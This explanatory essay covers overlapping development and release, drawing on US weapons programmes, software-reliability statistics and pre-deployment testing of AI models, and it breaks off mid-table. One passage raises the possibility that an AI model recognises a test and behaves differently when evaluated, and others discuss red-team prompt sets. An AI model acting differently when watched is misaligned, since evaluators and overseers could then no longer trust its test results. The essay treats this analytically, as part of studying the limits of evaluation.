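# Concurrent Development and Production, and What Decision-Makers Know at Release

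## What is concurrency, and why do organisations choose it?

Concurrency is the overlap between the development or testing of a system and its production or use. The term is common in weapons buying, where a factory may build missiles while engineers are still testing the design. Makers of aircraft, medicines and software do much the same. Overlap saves time, but it means that someone has to make the release decision while some of the evidence is still missing. The release decision allows a system to leave development and go into production, onto the market or into service.

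Concurrency is common. Glass (1988) surveyed 31 major US weapons programmes for the Congressional Budget Office in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* and classed 13 as highly concurrent. Nearly every major programme that had recently entered full-scale development showed at least some overlap between development and production.

### A sequential programme and an overlapping one

In a strictly sequential weapons programme, each step begins only when the one before it is finished. An armed service states what it needs, engineers design it, and a contractor builds prototypes. Development testing then checks under controlled conditions whether the system meets its technical specification, such as whether a missile specified to fly 20 kilometres does so on a test range. In operational testing, which comes next, users try production-standard items under realistic conditions. Soldiers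 rather than engineers fire the missile, at targets that behave like an enemy. Officials approve production only after this testing, and units enter service only after production. A fault found during testing leads to a redesign and a delay, but the factory has not yet built anything that needs correcting.

*Design Build Concurrency* (Birchler, Groo and Christle, 2009), a study for the US Navy by the research organisation CNA, describes the pure form of this sequence. The navy settles every requirement before inviting design bids, completes the whole design before inviting production bids, and has every component to hand before work starts on the first unit. The study calls this virtually impossible to achieve. Many planners would not want it anyway, since they see no reason to delay one part of a ship because the drawings for an unrelated part are incomplete.

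The Air Force's plan for the C-17 transport aircraft shows how far a real programme can depart from that ideal. Conahan (1990), in *Weapon Systems*, testified on it for the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Before the development aircraft had made its first flight, the Air Force expected to have 12 production aircraft on contract. By the end of flight testing it expected to have received 9 and to have begun assembling the 18th. In outline, the decisions move ahead of the results like this:

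| Decision | Results available in a sequential programme | Results available in an overlapping programme |
|---|---|---|
| Order parts with long delivery times | Development and operational tests | Design studies, perhaps early prototype tests |
| Approve a first small batch | Development and operational tests | Some development tests |
| Approve production at the full rate | Development and operational tests | Development tests and some or all operational tests |
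| Put units into service | Development and operational tests | Whatever the testers have finished by then |

In the United States, producing a small batch of a weapon is called low-rate initial production, and the law allows it before operational testing is complete. It supplies test items and shows whether the factory can make the weapon. The Pentagon cancels few programmes once it has approved even a low rate, so Glass dated the start of production from this approval rather than from the later approval of full-rate production. If a fault appears afterwards, the remedy is a retrofit, which means changing units already built.

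The information gap at release is everything that matters to the release decision but is unknown to the people making it. The gap may consist of a test that nobody ran, a test of a different version, a test under unrepresentative conditions, or a result that nobody passed on. Overlapping development and production leads most directly to tests that nobody has yet run, but a sequential programme can have any of the four problems.

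Developers of artificial intelligence go through comparable steps but use different terms. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability then available. Its developer saves versions of it, called checkpoints, during training, and customers may receive a later version than the one testers saw. An evaluation, the counterpart of the firing range, is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. A model may fail a task that it could manage with a better prompt, suitable tools or more attempts, so evaluators also need elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability in a test. A system card is the developer's report on its evaluations and its reasons for releasing the model.

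AI models involve hardly any production in the factory sense, because copying a model costs very little compared with training it. The overlap is therefore mostly between testing and use. It can begin with internal deployment, in which the company that made the model uses it, often before public release. It can continue through a staged release, in which the developer first releases a system to few users or with few functions, then widens access as evidence comes in.

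### Money, use and harm

Arguments about overlap often run together three commitments that carry very different risks.

One form of concurrency is paying for production early. Under the Pentagon's plan for the B-2 bomber, Conahan told senators, 31 aircraft would be on order and Congress would have appropriated more than $48 billion before anyone knew whether the aircraft could do its job. If the product falls short, the buyer loses money on scrapped parts, retrofits or a cancelled programme. The losses can be enormous, but the buyer can keep the aircraft on the ground until the test results are in.

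Using a system early is a separate step from producing it early. Once a system is in use, crews train on it, commanders plan around it, and the equipment it replaces may be retired. Early production makes early use possible but does not require it. For example, a vaccine manufacturer can fill vials while a trial is still running and destroy them if the trial fails. Early use can also happen with almost no production, as when an AI company's own staff work with a model that its evaluators are still testing.

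Exposing people to irreversible harm is a more serious commitment than either. In July 1969, six months after the Air Force had agreed to buy a second lot of C-5 cargo aircraft, cracks appeared in the wings, and the Air Force had to pay for an expensive modification. If a wing had failed in flight and killed the crew, no modification could have undone that. An injected dose also cannot be taken back, and neither can the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make up the trained system) once strangers have downloaded them.

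Most of the research on weapons concerns money and time. Glass measured cost growth and delay in reaching service, neither of which reflects injuries. Evidence that overlap does little damage to budgets is therefore a reason to consider paying early, but a much weaker reason to put people at risk early.

### Planned and unplanned overlap

Some programmes are planned so that development and production overlap. Others are planned as sequential but become concurrent later. Suppose that officials schedule twelve months of operational testing to end on the day of the production decision, but the test units arrive six months late. The officials can postpone the decision by six months. If they keep the original date, half of the testing will take place after the decision, and the programme will have become substantially concurrent without anyone planning it.

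A fixed date of this kind is a common source of schedule pressure, meaning a deadline that leaves less time than people expect the work to need. Conahan reported that GAO had reviewed programmes with planned concurrency and programmes that became concurrent because officials decided on production before significant operational testing. In four of six weapon systems that GAO examined for a report published on the day of his testimony, operational testing came one to three years after the initial production decision.

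Birchler and colleagues estimated unplanned concurrency by comparing a programme's original plan with its final accounts. In each, they calculated the share of development money that fell in the same years as production money, and they treated the difference as unplanned concurrency. They acknowledge that budget figures miss some overlaps. For example, a shipyard may still be building the hall where production is supposed to start, or a design office may be learning new software while it designs the ship.

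A manager who plans an overlap can prepare for it by ordering a small first lot, testing the riskiest parts early and reserving money for retrofits. When a delay causes the overlap, the manager may not have prepared. Tests also often run late because the design has problems, which is when committing to production is most likely to prove expensive.

### The reasons for overlap

Urgent need is the oldest reason for concurrency and the easiest to defend. Glass gives the example of the Pershing II missile, which the United States placed in Europe in the early 1980s to counter Soviet missiles already there. The officials whom Birchler and colleagues interviewed said that, for some items, lacking the weapon in a war would be worse than the probable cost of starting production before the design is complete. The strength of this argument depends on how imminent the threat is and whether the weapon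 works when it arrives.

Officials also worry about losing workers. If designers or welders have no work between phases, they leave, and the company later pays to recruit and train others. Birchler and colleagues cite a 2007 study of submarine design by the research organisation RAND, which found that letting work fall below half of its future peak seemed to do the most damage to later cost and schedule. Managers can overlap two phases to avoid such a gap in work, but the overlap also risks adding cost.

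Waiting can also make a design obsolete. An aircraft executive told the CNA team that, when production slips, engineers often have to develop new components to keep up with the threat or to replace parts that suppliers no longer make. The new components may be less proven than the parts that passed the tests, so a delay intended to reduce risk can increase it.

Some officials favour a short interval between design and production because it gives the customer less time to change the requirements. Glass similarly argues that tight schedules discourage design changes and leave fewer occasions for disruptive budget adjustments. Committing to a design early keeps out unnecessary additions, but it also makes problems that testing reveals more expensive to fix.

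Glass adds motives he calls less noble. A programme manager may want to see the weapon delivered before moving to another post, and a contractor has an interest in when the government commits production money.

In some programmes, planners underestimate the risk. According to Birchler and colleagues, a common "worst case" assumption is that a component one day late makes the finished product one day late. But some shipyards need ice-free water to deliver a ship, so a component that arrives a few weeks late can delay delivery by two or three months. Birchler and colleagues also cite a 1998 survey of 300 risk analysts in government and industry, in which 38 per cent of the cost-risk analysts had no formal or informal training in the subject, and managers ignored 18 per cent of unfavourable assessments. In other programmes, planners do not recognise the overlap because nobody knows at the outset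 that the design will need a certain piece of data. Many of the people interviewed ran acquisition programmes themselves and had every reason to present overlap as a considered choice, so it is hard to dismiss their view that misjudgement is one of its causes.

### How US policy has swung

The argument for urgency has usually prevailed in wartime. Glass recounts that the US Navy developed and produced depth charges within four months during the First World War, and that the Manhattan Project designed, developed and produced the first atomic bomb in three years. Between the wars, the services built prototypes, tested them at length and then bought small numbers. They largely returned to that sequence after 1945, but hurried the ballistic missiles of the 1950s because of Soviet progress in space.

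Overlap became a peacetime policy in the 1960s. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, introduced Total Package Procurement, under which one fixed-price contract covered both development and production. This gave contractors a reason to spend as little time and money as possible on development. The C-5 was bought under such a contract. In 1969 David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, reviewed the decade's programmes and concluded that one after another had run into trouble because production had started before engineering development ended. Under his remedy, called "fly before buy", contractors would build and test prototypes first, and a senior review council would stop any weapon from entering a new phase until it had completed the last.

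By 1977 the complaint was that programmes took too long. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, looked at 62 programmes from 1940 to 1977 and found no correlation between concurrency and success in meeting cost, schedule and performance goals. It recommended that the Pentagon encourage overlap between development and production. As Glass observes, the board did not publish detailed data or definitions, so nobody could check the finding closely. Even if the finding is correct, it is stronger evidence against Packard's diagnosis than for a policy of overlap.

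Trouble with two highly concurrent weapons, the B-1B bomber and the DIVAD anti-aircraft gun, turned opinion against concurrency again. Congress created an independent office for operational testing in 1983. In 1986 a presidential commission chaired by Packard called for competing prototypes and early operational tests, and the 1987 Defense Authorization Act limited how far production could go before initial operational testing was complete. The Pentagon's own regulations, however, directed the services to shorten programmes through concurrency "commensurate with risk", and a new rule allowed officials to approve production as early as the start of full-scale development. Conahan, speaking in May 1990, thought that changes in the security environment had removed the case for haste, and that the country could now wait to learn whether its weapons worked.

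Thirty-five years later GAO, by then the Government Accountability Office, was criticising delay. In *Defense Acquisition Reform*, Oakley told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that major programmes expected to take almost 12 years from their start to deliver a first capability. She blamed a rigid, linear process and presented as a model leading companies that overlap design, testing and production in short cycles. This is only a partial reversal, because those companies prove a new technology before they consider it for a product, and they begin with a version that has only the minimum functions.

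The executive branch went further. President Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14265* on 9 April 2025, and the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, published the plan it required in November as the *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*. The department promised to "accept more risk", reward managers whose risks paid off, and buy equipment that arrives sooner even if it does not meet every requirement. It also promised less oversight of testing, but more testers, ranges and equipment. Greater testing capacity could shrink the overlap between development and production by producing results earlier, whereas the other measures bring the production decision forward. Covington's *From DAS to WAS* (2025) reports that a memorandum Secretary Pete Hegseth presented on 7 November put the whole buying organisation on a "wartime footing". Michael Duffey, the department's chief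 weapons buyer, has described the policy more cautiously. "We're emphasizing speed, but we're not mandating speed," he told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Speed not a mandate for Pentagon acquisition overhaul, says top weapons buyer*.

Hegseth was blunter about AI in his strategy memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026). Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes him telling commanders to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the match between what an AI system does and what people intend it to do. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the passage belongs to a "Wartime Approach", under which officials are to handle risk assessments as if the country were already at war. The Navy has since adopted the same trade-off in its own AI strategy.

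## What can unfinished testing tell a decision-maker?

Unfinished tests still produce results, and whoever decides on release has to judge how much to rely on them. That depends partly on what has not yet been tested.

### Four kinds of information gap

Imagine a company that makes a pump for delivering medicine into a patient's vein. Its director has to decide whether to start selling the pump, and she could lack information in any of these ways:

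| Gap | Invented example |
|---|---|
| A test that nobody ran | The engineers have never left the pump running on its battery overnight. |
| A test of another version | The testers approved version 3.1 of the software, and the factory is installing version 3.2. |
| A test under unrepresentative conditions | The testers pumped water, but hospitals will pump thicker fluids. |
| A result that nobody passed on | A technician recorded a jammed valve and told nobody before the director approved sales. |

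Postponing the decision would give the engineers time for the overnight run, but the director still wouldn't learn about the jammed valve, and the tests would still have used water instead of a thicker liquid. A missing test is fairly easy to notice because the test plan lists it. A report marked "passed" looks the same whichever version was tested, so the director has to know to ask which one it was.

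Software testers often end up with results for a version other than the one being released. Dalal and McIntosh (1994), in *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code*, describe the assumption that code stays frozen during testing as common and "usually unwarranted". Programmers may deliver new parts during testing, and fixing each fault the testers find creates a version they have not tested. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes a conservative approach for safety-critical systems, which treats the program as new after every fix and counts only the failure-free running since then. By that standard, a team that changes its product the day before release has almost no test evidence for the version it releases.

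### What a clean run of tests rules out

Even if the testers have the right version and realistic conditions, and nothing has failed so far, the failure rate could still be well above zero. A short calculation shows how high it could be.

Let p be the unknown chance that the system fails on any one use. The chance that a single test run is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5% and solve for p:

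(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system gets through n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the rate that would have given it a 5% chance of doing so. For more than about 30 runs, the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut that medical statisticians call the rule of three.

With 300 clean runs the bound is 0.99%, so the testers have excluded only failure rates above about 1%. A fault that strikes once in 1,000 uses has a 74% chance (0.999^300) of getting through the same 300 runs unseen. If customers then use the system a million times, the fault will strike about 1,000 times, even though the testers made no mistake. The following table uses the run counts that *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives for three standards:

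| Clean runs | Failure rates excluded with 95% confidence | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 fault |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | Above 10% | 97% |
| 299 | Above 1% | 74% |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% | 5% |

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many test runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to eight public sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers from AI models. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% rate of harmful answers, but none has enough to rule out a 0.1% rate. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so a model that gave no harmful answers to any of them could still give one about once in every 700 prompts.

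Higher confidence also requires more testing. Littlewood calculates that for 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, testers need about 4,600 demands without a failure, and 46,000 for once in 10,000. He gives the example of the emergency shutdown software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, which was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The experts agreed that the evidence supported only one in 1,000, but engineers re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that this was enough. Testers ran a statistical test on the scale needed for the original requirement, but only after licensing.

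No practical amount of testing is enough for the most demanding reliability requirements. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A single test unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and testing 10,000 units at once would still take 114 years. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing gives a bound on the failure rate, but not one low enough for systems such as avionics. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is less pessimistic and argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. These positions are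 compatible because the difficulty depends on the level of reliability someone wants to claim. A buyer who only needs to rule out a 1-in-100 fault can do so with 300 successful runs and has little reason to wait for 3,000.

The probability that the true rate lies below the bound also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, show that for someone who starts with no useful prior knowledge, the chance of a system surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To claim an even chance of lasting a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, someone must essentially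 have believed the system could do so before the test began.

The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes an odd result of confusing the two in drug safety. When a side effect first appears after a medicine is on sale, regulatory guidance favours using 3/n to decide how common to call it. If none of 3,000 trial patients had the side effect, this method gives a frequency of 1 in 1,000, even if the true figure is 1 in 100,000.

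### What breaks the formula

The calculation treats every run as an independent draw from the situations the system will meet in use. Suppose testers run 30 scenarios ten times each. If the scenario largely determines whether the system fails, the repeats add little information, and n is closer to 30 than to 300. At n = 30, the upper bound is 9.5% rather than 1%.

Published AI results often need this kind of correction. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results that AI companies have reported. One OpenAI result covers repeated attempts at a single task, while one Anthropic result counts tasks that the model attempted 30 times each. In Google's Gemini report, the number of attempts varies from 5 to 30 depending on the task's difficulty. None of these counts can be used directly as n in the formula, and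 the formula can't be applied to a 0% reported without a count.

Unrepresentative test conditions are a worse problem than dependent runs, because more testing of the same sort does not fix them. Suppose the testers left out a kind of use that makes up 10% of real use. Their 300 runs without a failure then bound the failure rate at about 1% for the other 90% of uses but provide no bound for the omitted 10%, so the overall failure rate could be nearly 11%. Littlewood points out that a product's reliability always depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. He wrote that engineers had no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Hostile users are an extreme case because they look for inputs that make a system fail.

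The formula does not help when a system behaves differently under test, as an AI model might if it recognised the test. Even 300,000 clean runs would then be evidence only about the system's behaviour during tests.

Testers can also miss failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who compile medical evidence, advises readers of a trial with no reported harm to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. If testers notice only half of all failures, the bound doubles to about 6/n. If a harm takes two years to develop, a six-month trial will miss it no matter how many patients take part.

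Some recent methods provide more information from a limited number of tests than a count of passes does. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query produces an unwanted behaviour, even when that probability is tiny. They found that the largest of these probabilities grow predictably as the number of queries rises, which let them forecast behaviour at up to 1,000 times the number of queries they had tested. The test queries still have to resemble those the model will receive in use.

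*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) deals with types of failure that testers have not yet seen. The number of types that have appeared exactly once is a useful clue to how often new types will appear. If 3,000 test sessions include 30 such types, roughly 1% of future sessions will probably show a new one. A long list of one-off failures is therefore a reason to keep testing, even if the engineers have fixed everything on it.

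### How many faults remain when testing stops early?

Most tests of complex systems do find faults, and the decision-maker then wants to know how many are left. Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, proposed a simple and widely used model. Let a be the total number of faults that unlimited testing would be expected to reveal, and m(t) the number expected by time t. If testers discover faults at a rate proportional to the number remaining, then

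dm/dt = b(a − m), which gives m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

where b measures how quickly testing uncovers the remaining faults. With a = 100 and b = 0.1 a week, testers find about 33 faults in the first 4 weeks and 93 in 26 weeks. Stopping at week 4 therefore leaves 67 faults in the product and stopping at week 26 leaves 7. Another 22 weeks after that would turn up fewer than 7 more.

The model also gives the chance of running for a further period without a failure, assuming that use after release resembles testing. The chance of getting through the next week without a failure is almost zero at week 4 and still only 49% at week 26.

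*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists the assumptions behind these figures, including that every fault has the same constant chance of causing a failure in a given period and that programmers remove each fault instantly and perfectly. Neither assumption is realistic. Littlewood reproduces data that the IBM researcher Edward Adams published in 1984 on faults in nine large software products. About a third of the faults in each product were so rare that one would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running, while a few caused failures thousands of times as often. Testers tend to find the frequent faults early, so the first fixes improve reliability most. This helps someone who has to release early, unless one of the rare faults is deadly.

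It also means that later testing improves reliability less than the same amount of earlier testing. In data from a command and control system, the estimated average time between failures was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing and fixing. After 74,364 seconds, nearly twelve times as much testing, the estimated average was 1,054 seconds, less than four times as long.

A more serious objection is that fixes can be imperfect. Littlewood notes that most models of this type treat fixes as perfect or average out the effects of bad ones, although a bad fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. He considers this the strongest reason not to rely on such models for safety-critical software.

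Another problem with stopping early is that a and b are unknown, and a short test may not reveal them. A second product might have 200 faults and a discovery rate of 0.045 a week. The model predicts that testing will find 18 faults in the product above and 17 in the second after two weeks, and 33 in both after four. Chance variation would hide the difference, even though at week 4 the first product has 67 faults left and the second has 167. By week 26, with 93 faults found in the first and 138 in the second, the two would be easy to tell apart. Stopping at week 4 therefore leaves more faults in the product and makes it hard to know how many more.

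Choosing a different model may not solve the problem. *Optimum Testing Time of Software using Size-Biased Concepts* (2019) says that the hundreds of models researchers have proposed have complicated the developer's decision. Littlewood is more hopeful, because engineers can compare each model's past predictions with the failures that followed and learn which to trust for a given product. But this requires a reasonably long record of failures, which a team that stops testing early does not have.

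### When to stop

Researchers have used the fault-finding curve to develop rules for choosing a release date. The usual trade-off is that another week of testing costs money and delays the benefits of release, but a fault costs more to fix after release than before. Testing should continue as long as finding faults for another week saves more than the week costs.

In the example with 100 faults, testers find 10 faults a week at first, and the rate then declines. Suppose each late fix costs 1 unit more than an early one and a week of testing costs 2 units. The best time to stop is then after about 16 weeks, when the rate has fallen to 2 a week and about 20 faults remain. If a week costs more than 10 units, even the first week costs more than it saves. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) also concludes, from Goel and Okumoto's own cost rule,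 that very high costs of testing or delay favour no testing at all.

In 1988, Siddhartha Dalal and Colin Mallows published a rule for deciding when to stop testing that takes account of how many bugs the testers have found so far. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) applies it to a simulated program with 1,250 bugs. If a day of testing costs as much as the extra expense of fixing five bugs after release instead of before, the team should stop after 82 days, having found 989 bugs, with about 261 probably remaining. If a day costs only as much as the extra expense of fixing one bug after release, the team should continue until about 52 remain. Deliberately releasing software with hundreds of bugs is sensible if each causes a small inconvenience and the programmers can send out a correction.

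The rule gives every bug the same average cost, so it is less suitable when one of the 261 might kill someone. Ruggeri and Soyer (2017), in *Game and Decision Models for Software Testing*, describe an alternative in which the developer sets a minimum level of reliability and then finds the cheapest release date that meets it. They also report a concern that errors in the assumed costs can shift the recommended date. In addition, these costs are usually only the maker's. Dalal and Mallows (1990), in *Some graphical aids for deciding when to stop testing software*, include the cost of unhappy customers and of repairs in the field, but such a calculation leaves out harm to bystanders unless somebody adds it.

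### What is it worth to wait for a test?

The choice is simpler to calculate when the concern is one serious defect rather than many small ones. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of a serious defect. Releasing it brings a gain of 10, but also a loss of 100 if the defect is present. A test would catch 80% of such defects and never raise a false alarm.

Releasing now is worth 10 − (0.1 × 100) = 0. If the decision-maker tests first, there is an 8% chance that the test finds the defect, and she then withholds the product and neither gains nor loses. There is a 92% chance that the test finds nothing, and she then releases the product and gains 10, which adds 9.2 on average. In 2% of all cases, the test misses the defect and she loses 100, which subtracts 2 on average. Testing first is therworth 9.2 − 2 = 7.2, minus the loss from delay, so it is better than releasing now if that loss is less than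 7.2.

The same answer comes from multiplying the chance that the test finds a defect by the harm that withholding the product avoids, after subtracting the gain forgone: 0.1 × 0.8 × (100 − 10) = 7.2. In the table below, each row changes one input:

| Case | Release now | Test first, before the cost of delay | Waiting pays if delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
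| Chance of a defect is 1% | 9 | 9.72 | 0.72 |
| Loss from a defect is 20 | 8 | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| Gain from release is 50 | 40 | 44 | 4 |
| Test catches 30% of defects | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Loss from a defect is 1,000 | −90 | −10.8 | Never on this test alone |

Early release is the better choice in several of these cases if delay is at all expensive. With a 1% chance of a defect and a delay that costs 1, releasing now is worth 9 and testing first is worth 8.72. Poor tests and false alarms also weaken the case for waiting. If the test wrongly rejected 10% of sound products, the value of testing first in the original example would fall from 7.2 to 6.3.

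In the last row, even a clean result does not justify release, because the test misses too many defects for a loss of that size. Releasing after a clean result would break even only if the test caught about 91% of defects. Below that rate, the best choice is to hold the product back, whatever the deadline.

People who agree about the product can still disagree about waiting, because they bear different costs. If a defect would cause a loss of 100 and the company would bear only 20 of it, its managers will value waiting at 0.8, although its value to everyone combined is 7.2. Competition can widen the difference. Ruggeri and Soyer describe a 1995 model by Zeephongsekul and Chiera in which two software companies compete for a sale and the first to succeed shuts out the other. Delay can cost the slower company the sale, but a customer who has bought a working product from its rival may have lost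 nothing.

All of this assumes that the decision-maker can withhold the product at no cost when the test finds a defect. If units have already been built, she has to scrap or retrofit them. If that costs 50, the value of waiting falls from 7.2 to 0.08 × (90 − 50) = 3.2. The cost grows with the number of units, so at 5 per unit, waiting is worth 6.4 with 2 units built, 3.2 with 10 and nothing with 18. Under its plan for the C-17, the Air Force would have faced this kind of cost for any serious defect found late in flight testing.

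Beyond 18 units in this example, correcting the defect costs more than the net loss from releasing the product with it, so a decision-maker who counts only these costs would release the product even if the test found the defect. The test can no longer change her decision and is not worth waiting for. Building early may still make sense if it shortens the delay enough, and models of overlapping tasks try to calculate this trade-off. A small first batch preserves most of the value of the test. An online service has even less to correct, because its operator can replace the software for every user at once, but this does not help anyone the service has already harmed.

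## Do overlapping programmes cost more and finish later?

If faults found late are expensive to correct in units already built, programmes with more overlap should exceed their budgets by more on average. Three statistical reviews of US weapons programmes found a weak relationship between overlap and cost overruns, or none. GAO's auditors still treat development during production as a serious risk, and they found large differences between well-prepared and poorly prepared programmes. Because the auditors compared programmes by preparation rather than overlap, their findings conflict less with the three reviews than they seem to.

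### Overlap measured in testing time

In his study for the Congressional Budget Office, Glass defined concurrency as the share of initial operational testing time that falls after the approval of production:

C = (t₂ − P) / (t₂ − t₁) × 100

Glass measures concurrency as the share of the testing period that remains when officials approve low-rate production. If testing runs for 12 months and approval comes at month 4, 8 months remain and concurrency is 67%. If officials wait until the last day of testing, concurrency is zero. Glass would have preferred to count tests instead of months, but the records were incomplete.

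The formula does not include how much the buyer has committed. A programme that orders 10 missiles at month 4 gets the same score as one that orders 1,000. A programme with two of its three weeks of testing still to do also scores 67%.

Glass applied the formula to 14 weapons that had entered full-scale development in the 1970s. He compared each weapon's latest unit cost with the original estimate, after removing the effects of revised inflation forecasts and order quantities. He measured delay as the slip in the date when the first military unit was ready to use the weapon, divided by the time originally planned. The Copperhead artillery shell, for example, was 41 months late, which was 84% of its planned schedule. The medians in this table are calculated from his figures for the individual weapons:

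| Overlap | Weapons | Average unit cost, % of estimate | Median unit cost, % of estimate | Average delay, % of planned time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (66% or more) | 4 | 288 | 242 | 50 |
| Medium (33% to 66%) | 5 | 233 | 232 | 71 |
| Low (below 33%) | 5 | 193 | 174 | 59 |

Average cost rises with overlap, but the high-overlap group's average depends heavily on the Copperhead, which cost 527% of its estimate. Without it, the group averages 208%, less than the medium-overlap group.

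Across all 14 weapons, the correlation between overlap and cost growth is 0.38, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overlap accounts for about 14% of the variation in cost growth. Removing the Copperhead lowers the correlation only to about 0.33, so the relationship does not depend on that one weapon. The correlation could still be due to chance. With 14 cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.76, and if overlap and cost growth were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would still appear about 18% of the time. If the true correlation were 0.38, a study would need around 50 programmes to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

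Glass found an even weaker relationship between overlap and delay. He gives the correlation as 0.12, but the data in his table give −0.12, so weapons with more overlap tended to slip slightly less. Individual programmes varied widely. The CH-53 helicopter had no overlap by this measure and slipped by 139% of its planned time, while the UH-60 helicopter still had half of its testing to come at approval and slipped by 1%.

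Slippage also doesn't show whether overlap saved time. Suppose an overlapping programme is planned to take five years and takes seven, while a sequential programme for the same weapon would have taken eight years, as planned. The overlapping programme finishes 40% late but still delivers the weapon a year sooner.

### Overlap measured in money

In 1977 the Defense Science Board found no correlation across 62 programmes, a sample large enough to detect a true correlation of 0.38 nearly nine times in ten. But without the board's definitions, nobody can rule out that a crude measure of overlap hid a real relationship.

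For their 2009 study at CNA, Birchler and colleagues began with 43 programmes and kept the 28 for which they could make consistent cost comparisons. They measured overlap from budgets, counting development money as overlapping only from the first production batch onwards and ignoring the last 5% of development money. They converted costs to 2009 dollars and adjusted for changes in the number of units ordered, using a learning curve, which describes how unit costs fall as a factory gains experience.

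The officials Birchler and colleagues interviewed expected moderate overlap to be best, because too little would lengthen the programme and too much would add technical risk. Birchler and colleagues looked for this U-shaped pattern in six comparisons, matching planned, actual and unplanned overlap with cost growth in both production and development. They then fitted more flexible curves and resampled the data thousands of times to see whether the shapes persisted. They found no consistent relationship. They also cite a 2006 RAND study that found no statistical link between concurrency and cost growth.

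In one comparison, production costs grew by about 110% on average in programmes with planned overlap below 30%, and by about 50% in those above it. The difference was statistically significant at the 95% level, but the researchers chose the 30% dividing line after seeing where the curve bent. Even if they had chosen it in advance, six independent comparisons would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one such result by luck. There was also no similar pattern for actual overlap. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that planning more overlap saves money.

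Supporters of overlap have nevertheless cited this result, or a very similar one. *In Praise Of Concurrency*, a Lexington Institute advocacy article, cites Defense Acquisition University researchers who found that low levels of concurrency were more problematic than high ones. The article does not name the study, and the finding is so close to CNA's that it should not count as independent confirmation.

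Unplanned overlap initially looked like a better predictor. A U-shaped curve explained 59% of the variation in development cost growth, after adjustment for the number of terms in the model. This fell to 13% when one artillery munition, SADARM, was excluded, because its development costs had grown by more than 700%.

The way overlap is measured creates some of the relationship between unplanned overlap and development cost. A programme might plan to spend $500 million on development, all before production starts. If a design problem then adds $200 million of development work but the production date stays the same, development costs grow by 40% and measured overlap rises from zero to about a quarter. The design problem caused both increases, so the correlation would not show that overlap had raised the cost.

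Birchler and colleagues' evidence is too imprecise to support their conclusion that there was "no valid reason" to avoid funding development and production in the same years. At 20% planned overlap, for instance, their curves were compatible with production cost growth anywhere from 50% to more than 100%, so overlap could raise or lower costs considerably.

### How a real effect could stay hidden

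Neither Glass nor the CNA team studied cancelled programmes. Glass included only systems that the services had produced and deployed, which excludes the cancelled DIVAD gun. The CNA sample contains only programmes that had reached initial operational capability, the point at which a first unit can use the system. If overlap sometimes leads to cancellation, both samples omit the most expensive failures. Birchler and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusions to mature programmes. But officials also cancel sequential programmes, so adding the cancelled ones would not necessarily make overlap look worse. Adding them would require data on how much each programme had spent and how many units the buyer had to scrap.

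The measures of overlap are also rough. CNA's method counts development money spent on improvements to later ships as overlap with the ships a yard is currently building. It leaves out a radar that another programme is developing for those current ships, even though a delay to the radar could hold them up. If a programme finished operational testing before approval but continued to develop an upgrade, Glass's method could give it a score of zero and CNA's a high score. Random errors of this kind tend to weaken correlations and can hide a real relationship.

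Managers do not choose overlap at random, either. They may use it for easy designs, where they expect few faults, or for urgent weapons, which may receive extra money and attention but also rely on unproven technology. Suppose that overlap always adds 30 percentage points to cost growth. Familiar designs would otherwise grow by 20% and new designs by 80%, and there are 10 programmes of each kind. Managers overlap 8 of the familiar designs and 2 of the new ones:

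| Group | Familiar designs | New designs | Average cost growth |
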